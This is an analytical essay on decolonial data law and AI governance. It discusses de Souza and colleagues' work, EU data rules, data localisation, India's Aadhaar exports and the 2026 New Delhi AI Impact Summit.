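The benchmarks are useful for finding gaps, but they aren't ranked, so a legislator would have to decide which matters more when they conflict. For example, a public data trust may serve the majority well while giving the state a list of an unpopular minority's members. Some of what Taylor, de Souza and colleagues asked for has become law. The final AI Act of 2024 requires certain users of high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights, although this doesn't show that the study influenced the Act. They have since reworked the benchmarks in a journal article, *Governing artificial intelligence means governing data*.

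### What researchers can do with a right to data

These benchmarks are of little use if outsiders cannot see what companies and governments do with data. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers demand data from the largest online platforms. De Souza and Jef Ausloos, a legal scholar in Amsterdam, held a workshop on such rights in March 2023 with about 30 participants from five continents. The workshop led to a free book, *The Many Faces of Data Access* (2025).

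In a chapter on Brazil, André Ramiro, Pedro Amaral and Marcos César M. Pereira describe filing freedom of information requests about the surveillance tools of police and intelligence agencies, and receiving convoluted claims of secrecy in response. In their introduction to the book, Ausloos and de Souza use this case to warn about "pretend-transparency", in which a state can point to its transparency law while the public learns little. The right to request information still had some value, because a refusal is a document that researchers can publish and challenge.

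The editors themselves argue that researchers should also question their appetite for data, which they call the "academic data gaze", the habit of treating digital data as the main source of valid evidence. It leads scholars to study whatever is easiest to obtain. Twitter became the most studied social media platform largely because its data was relatively open, and many of the studies drew conclusions from biased samples. Scholars who rely on available data also miss what nobody records. Ausloos and de Souza borrow an example from the artist and academic Mimi Ọnụọha, who points out that police forces collect vast amounts of data but very little about their own brutality.

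They add that a right to data mostly helps people who have the skills and money to use it. A long list of new access rules can work like a denial-of-service attack, in which hackers crash a website by flooding it with requests, because small organisations exhaust themselves trying to understand the rules. Article 40 also covers only research on risks within the EU, so a scholar who wants to know how a platform affected an election in Kenya cannot use it to get data.

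The warning about easy data is fair, but it also supports giving researchers a legal right of access. Twitter's data was open only because the company chose to share it, and in 2023 its new owner ended free access for researchers. With an enforceable right, they could at least have contested that decision.

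## The case for decolonial data law and AI governance

In July 2023 the lawyer Mercy Mutemi petitioned Kenya's National Assembly on behalf of young Kenyans who had labelled data for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, through the contractor Sama. They earned about $2 an hour sorting violent, racist and sexist material without proper preparation or safeguards. Mutemi asked the Assembly to investigate both companies and to regulate this kind of work.

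*Decolonial Data Law and Governance* (2024), by de Souza, Hellen Mukiri Smith and Linnet Taylor, introduces a special issue of ten papers that grew out of the Global Data Justice project. The three editors argue that nobody can govern data fairly without first dealing with the power relations left by colonial rule.

It is unclear what the Assembly did about the petition. Other Kenyan workers have made more progress in the courts. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that former Facebook moderators, whom Sama had also employed, could sue Meta in Kenya. Meta had denied that Kenyan courts had jurisdiction over it. The ruling did not decide whether Meta had wronged the moderators.

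### Coloniality

The editors' main concept, coloniality, comes from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano. It means relations of power and knowledge that colonial rule created and that outlast it. Quijano described four levers of control:

- The economy, through taking land and resources and exploiting labour. The Kenyan labellers' wages are an example from the data industry.
- Authority, meaning control of institutions. Foreign donors who help to write a country's data law have some of this.
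- Gender and sexuality, which Quijano linked to education and the family. The editors do not list this lever among those that the special issue covers.
- Knowledge, including how people understand themselves. Researchers and journalists, for example, tend to study AI rules in Europe, the United States and China, then describe everyone else's by comparison.

Coloniality explains some of the editors' cases better than others. Venezuela became a large source of low-paid data workers as its economy collapsed, and de Souza and colleagues present this as part of a long history of colonial extraction. Yet Venezuela has been independent for two centuries, and its own government did much to cause the collapse. Poverty and weak labour law might be enough to explain the low pay. The editors answer that colonialism left countries too poor to build their own digital infrastructure, so foreign platforms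 could enter on their own terms. This is more convincing for Kenya, which became independent only in 1963. Whichever explanation is right, the labellers needed much the same things: better pay, counselling and a labour inspector with power over the contractor.

### Three proposals

De Souza and his co-editors first want to dismantle hegemonic structures, the arrangements that let a few states, companies and donors decide what happens to everyone else's data. In the special issue, Verónica Mery looks to constitutions for this. Chile's proposed constitution recognised the right of Indigenous peoples to preserve and develop their ancestral knowledge, and Mery thinks clauses like this could strengthen data protection and weaken digital colonialism. She accepts that a constitution may be a pact among elites. But an elected convention with seats reserved for Indigenous peoples wrote this one, and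 62 per cent of voters still rejected it in September 2022. Few of their many reasons had to do with data, but the result shows that a text can be local and decolonial without being popular.

The editors next propose incorporating pluriversality, the idea that many forms of knowledge and ways of living coexist, so no single one should set universal rules. De Souza had already applied this idea to products in 2022, when he called for designing for many worlds. The simplest example in the special issue is Nanjala Nyabola's Kiswahili Digital Rights Project, which translated the main digital rights terms from English so that East Africans could argue for their rights in a language they use every day. Nyabola plans versions in Somali and isiZulu. Like Justice Adda's translated judgments, the project changes who can join the debate but not the rules themselves.

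Edmund Terem proposes changing the rules themselves. Terem criticises human rights approaches for focusing on the individual and draws on Ubuntu, an African philosophy that understands people through their relations with others. The African Union's 2014 Malabo Convention goes some way towards this by providing that data processing should respect the rights of local communities as well as those of individuals.

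These rights can conflict. Suppose a village agrees to share its health records with a drug company and one woman refuses. A judge applying pluriversality would have to take both the village's norms and hers seriously, but the principle doesn't settle which should prevail. De Souza and colleagues recognize part of this problem when they warn that local norms may carry a coloniality of their own. They suggest separating pre-colonial norms from later ones and studying which norms communities value. But the age of a norm doesn't show whether it treats the woman fairly, and someone still has to decide who speaks for the village.

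The editors also rely on universal standards. They condemn Israel's use of facial recognition to control the movement of Palestinians because it dehumanises people, and they want powerful states to make sure the technology they export promotes social justice. These demands are reasonable, but the position would be easier to defend if the editors said openly that some minimum protections hold everywhere and that pluriversality applies to what countries build on top of them.

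Their last proposal is to decentre data and technology by starting from the wider injustice and asking what part the technology plays in it. In the special issue, an artist and researcher who publishes as diane argues that data depends on land, and so on the people who live there. The 2023 protests in Chile and Uruguay show why decentring is useful. Residents feared that new data centres would take water they needed for drinking and farming during a drought, and a data protection officer would have no say over that water.

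This is close to de Souza's criticism of legal tech for defining problems by what software can fix. It also guards against a habit of his own field, where specialists may be tempted to see every injustice as a problem of data law. The editors acknowledge that they ran the special issue from a Dutch university with European research money, and they write that universities often perform decolonisation while their hiring continues to reproduce inequalities of race, class, caste and gender.

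### The Brussels Effect

Much of the editors' case against current data law concerns the Brussels Effect, the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for how the European Union's market size and regulatory power spread its rules abroad. Companies may apply EU rules worldwide because running one version of a product is cheaper than running several, and governments may pass laws modelled on the EU's. Patricia Boshe and Carolina Goberna show in the special issue that some African and Latin American countries used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, as a blueprint. Aid can add to the pressure on governments. Germany's development agency, GIZ, has helped African countries write data protection laws while also helping them digitise their identity systems.

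De Souza and colleagues write that countries often have no choice but to copy EU rules, because their trade with the EU depends on compatible ones. Countries whose firms process European customers' data do face this pressure. But governments can also copy by choice, since drafting a law from scratch is slow and expensive, and local campaigners may want the rights that Europeans already have. The special issue also describes governments that changed the model. Rwanda, South Africa and Nigeria added clauses that keep certain data inside the country, and the editors say Kenya did too.

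In a paper, Anushka Mittal writes that two thirds of the articles of India's constitution were made without any real Indian involvement. Much of the text comes from British statutes, but an Indian assembly debated all of it and adopted it in 1949. A country can knowingly keep a foreign rule because it finds it useful.

The editors also claim that the GDPR mainly promotes market interests and that protecting rights comes second. They cite Article 22, which permits automated decisions with limited protections, and Articles 44 to 50, which they say encourage companies to send data abroad. Both examples support the claim less clearly than they suggest. Article 22 begins by giving people the right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, then makes exceptions, such as when a person gives explicit consent. Articles 44 to 50 allow transfers only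 under certain conditions, and in 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the main arrangement for sending data to the United States because it did not protect Europeans well enough.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *Europe’s Cookie Law Is Really a Law About Surveillance*, points out that EU law recognises two fundamental rights where Americans speak simply of privacy. One protects private life, the home and communications, and the other protects personal data. The editors' claim that the GDPR also serves markets is better supported, since the regulation's full title includes the free movement of data. The exceptions in Article 22 also favour companies when people have little bargaining power. Someone who urgently needs a loan, for example, will probably consent to whatever the lender asks.

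### Keeping data at home

The clauses that Rwanda, Kenya and others added are examples of data localisation, a requirement to store or process data inside the country. Kenya's 2019 law lets the government designate certain kinds of personal data as strategically important and require companies to process them only in Kenya. De Souza and colleagues think localisation, "where equitably enforced", can be an antidote to coloniality because it limits multinational companies' ability to move data and profit from it.

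Much depends on that condition. Data that a company must keep in Nairobi is easier for Kenyan police and intelligence agencies to reach, and people who fear their own government may be safer with their messages on a server abroad. The editors note that China, Russia and India tie localisation to nationalism and national security. They also cite Kushang Mishra's paper on India, which argues that a state can claim sovereignty over data in anticolonial language and use that claim to dominate marginalised groups at home. They don't say who would ensure fair enforcement. Independent courts and a data regulator that ministers cannot dismiss would be the obvious candidates, and where these are weak, localisation may benefit the government more than its citizens.

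Local storage also poses a practical difficulty because it needs local data centres, and the editors object to the water and electricity that data centres consume in Chile and Uruguay. If an American company owns the data centre, the country may supply the water and electricity while much of the profit still goes abroad.

### The EU AI Act and the Bletchley Park summit

The editors wrote before the EU had finished its AI Act, and they expected it to spread as the GDPR had. The draft covered foreign companies that sold AI systems in the EU and some whose systems produced results for use there. The editors feared that other countries might adopt the rules without adapting them to local conditions, and might also copy the gaps in them. Human rights groups had complained that the draft left much biometric surveillance legal, and they wanted the EU to stop European firms from exporting systems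 that it banned at home.

Asking the EU to export fewer rules is consistent with asking it to protect people elsewhere, because a ban on such sales would restrain European companies and leave other countries free to write their own laws. The final Act of 2024 contains no such ban, so the second fear was well founded.

The Act is now partly in force. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. But CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, reports that EU institutions took steps to weaken the Act's safeguards after adopting it, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems.

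Other countries have mostly borrowed from the Act rather than copied it. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" systems but, unlike the EU's, does not list banned uses. India chose broad principles instead of a general AI law. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that sorts AI systems by risk, much as the EU does. In the special issue, Hana Mesquita A. Figueira, Marina Gonçalves Garrote and Rafael A. F. Zanatta object that Brazil's draft put too much weight on free markets and innovation and ignored the country's social conditions. CIVICUS credits Brazilian campaigners with resisting an even weaker plan for self-regulation, which companies had lobbied for. In that dispute, European-style rules were hardly a colonial imposition, since they were a defence against corporate power.

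The editors also feared a "Washington or Bletchley Park effect", in which the United States and Britain would spread their own values through their AI initiatives, as the EU had done through its laws. In November 2023, Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries agreed to keep meeting about AI risks. A few days earlier, the White House had issued an executive order on AI.

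This was only a passing remark, and later events have weakened it. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The Bletchley declaration was not binding, and Britain soon lost control of the agenda. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, trace how the focus of the summits moved from safety at Bletchley to "impact" in Delhi. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Britain and the United States refused to sign a declaration that 61 other countries accepted.

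### Aadhaar and India's digital exports

India is a hard case for an argument about coloniality, because it is a former colony that now sells its own model to others. Aadhaar, its biometric identity system, has almost 1.4 billion enrolments. The Supreme Court of India declared privacy a fundamental right in 2017 but upheld Aadhaar in 2018, mainly for welfare and subsidies. De Souza and colleagues argue that the ruling helped make a nominally voluntary system compulsory for much of the population. People had to hand over biometric data to collect food rations or fuel subsidies, and some who could not register lost access to welfare. In 2019 Parliament changed the law so private companies could use the database too.

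De Souza's own earlier work gives a reason to support Aadhaar. The justice gap that he and Spohr described in 2021 included people with no legal identity, and a cheap national system can give them one. The harm comes from making Aadhaar the only way to prove who you are, because a person with worn fingerprints may then be unable to collect rice.

The editors blame the export of Aadhaar largely on international donors. Bill Gates announced in 2018 that his foundation was funding the World Bank to take the approach to other countries. India has since become an enthusiastic exporter. Sajjanhar (2025), in *India's Digital Infrastructure Is Going Global*, describes how India's commerce minister promoted Aadhaar-based systems during trade talks in London. India was thus offering its identity system to its former colonial ruler. Rajkotwala and Jadhav (2026), in *Before India Exports Digital Public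 Infrastructure, It Should Define It at Home*, count agreements with at least 24 countries. Quijano's levers, such as control of institutions, still partly describe these exports, but a theory centred on Europe and America does not easily explain why the Indian government is using those levers. Mishra's paper on the Indian state comes closer to explaining this.

These agreements cover digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange that public and private services are built on. The University of Warwick lists this among de Souza's current projects, along with AI governance, and law and design. In a lexicon from his department there, Emrys Schoemaker explains that it appeals to governments because building on open standards and open-source software should make them less dependent on foreign suppliers. Yet systems on this scale need a great deal of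 cloud computing, which most governments, including India's, buy from Microsoft, Amazon or Google. Schoemaker adds that whatever sovereignty remains belongs to the state, and that Indigenous peoples and local communities have their own claims to it.

Other countries can copy India's software more easily than its legal safeguards, because India has few safeguards. Rajkotwala and Jadhav note that no Indian statute defines digital public infrastructure or sets out the protections it must have. Aadhaar has its own law, but the main payments network and Digi Yatra, which checks airline passengers by facial recognition, belong to non-profit companies outside the Right to Information Act, so citizens cannot use that act to demand the companies' records.

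Digi Yatra shows what can go wrong. The government said passengers' data stayed on their phones and went only to airports. In 2024, technical reporting alleged that the original app had also sent data to Amazon servers associated with a private vendor. No one had been required to check the app independently before millions of people used it. India's data protection act requires annual audits and impact assessments only from organisations the government has designated, however many people a system covers.

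### The India AI Impact Summit

India made its largest bid for leadership on AI in February 2026, when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. 9DASHLINE's *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* reports that more than 100 countries, 20 heads of state or government and 500 business leaders attended. It was the first summit in the series held in the Global South. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, welcomed it in *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) as proof that their needs could be central to the agenda.

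The benchmarks that de Souza and his Tilburg colleagues reworked for AI in January 2025, including inclusiveness and accountability, offer a way to judge AI governance. In *Governing AI (also) means governing markets, institutions and people*, a reply to their critics, Taylor, de Souza and colleagues (2025) asked whether the "AI wars" had made data governance obsolete. The title implies that data is only part of the problem, which fits the 2024 proposal to decentre data.

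The summit had a mixed record on inclusiveness. It was the first in the series that people could attend without an invitation. But according to Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*, Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, pointed out that civil society groups were shut out of the main discussions on the day the technology executives appeared. The dates also clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, find that civil society and academics have had little meaningful part in the summits across the series, even as organisers talk more about including them. Holding a summit in Delhi helped by giving more governments a voice, but a government's attendance does not mean that workers such as Nairobi's data labellers are represented.

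The results were modest on accountability too. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026) counts 88 signatories to the outcome, well above the total in Paris, but 9DASHLINE points out that the summit's declarations were non-binding. The motto, "Welfare for all, happiness of all", is so vague that it is hard to hold a government to it. In Derechos Digitales' *AI Impact Summit* (2026), participants from this Latin American digital rights group wondered what "welfare" and "happiness" meant.

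The declaration's main public good is an "AI commons", a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that any country can adapt. Basu (2026), in *What India’s Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us*, sees such collections as a way for India to lead the Global South without taking sides between the great powers. They cost little and come with no conditions, so a small ministry may find them useful. But Basu worries that a catalogue of successes will leave out the critics of each system, and that other governments will then adopt technology that works badly or violates rights. Basu proposes that each entry list the problems alongside the benefits. A welfare minister in another country would then learn from the entry on Aadhaar about the people who lost their rations.
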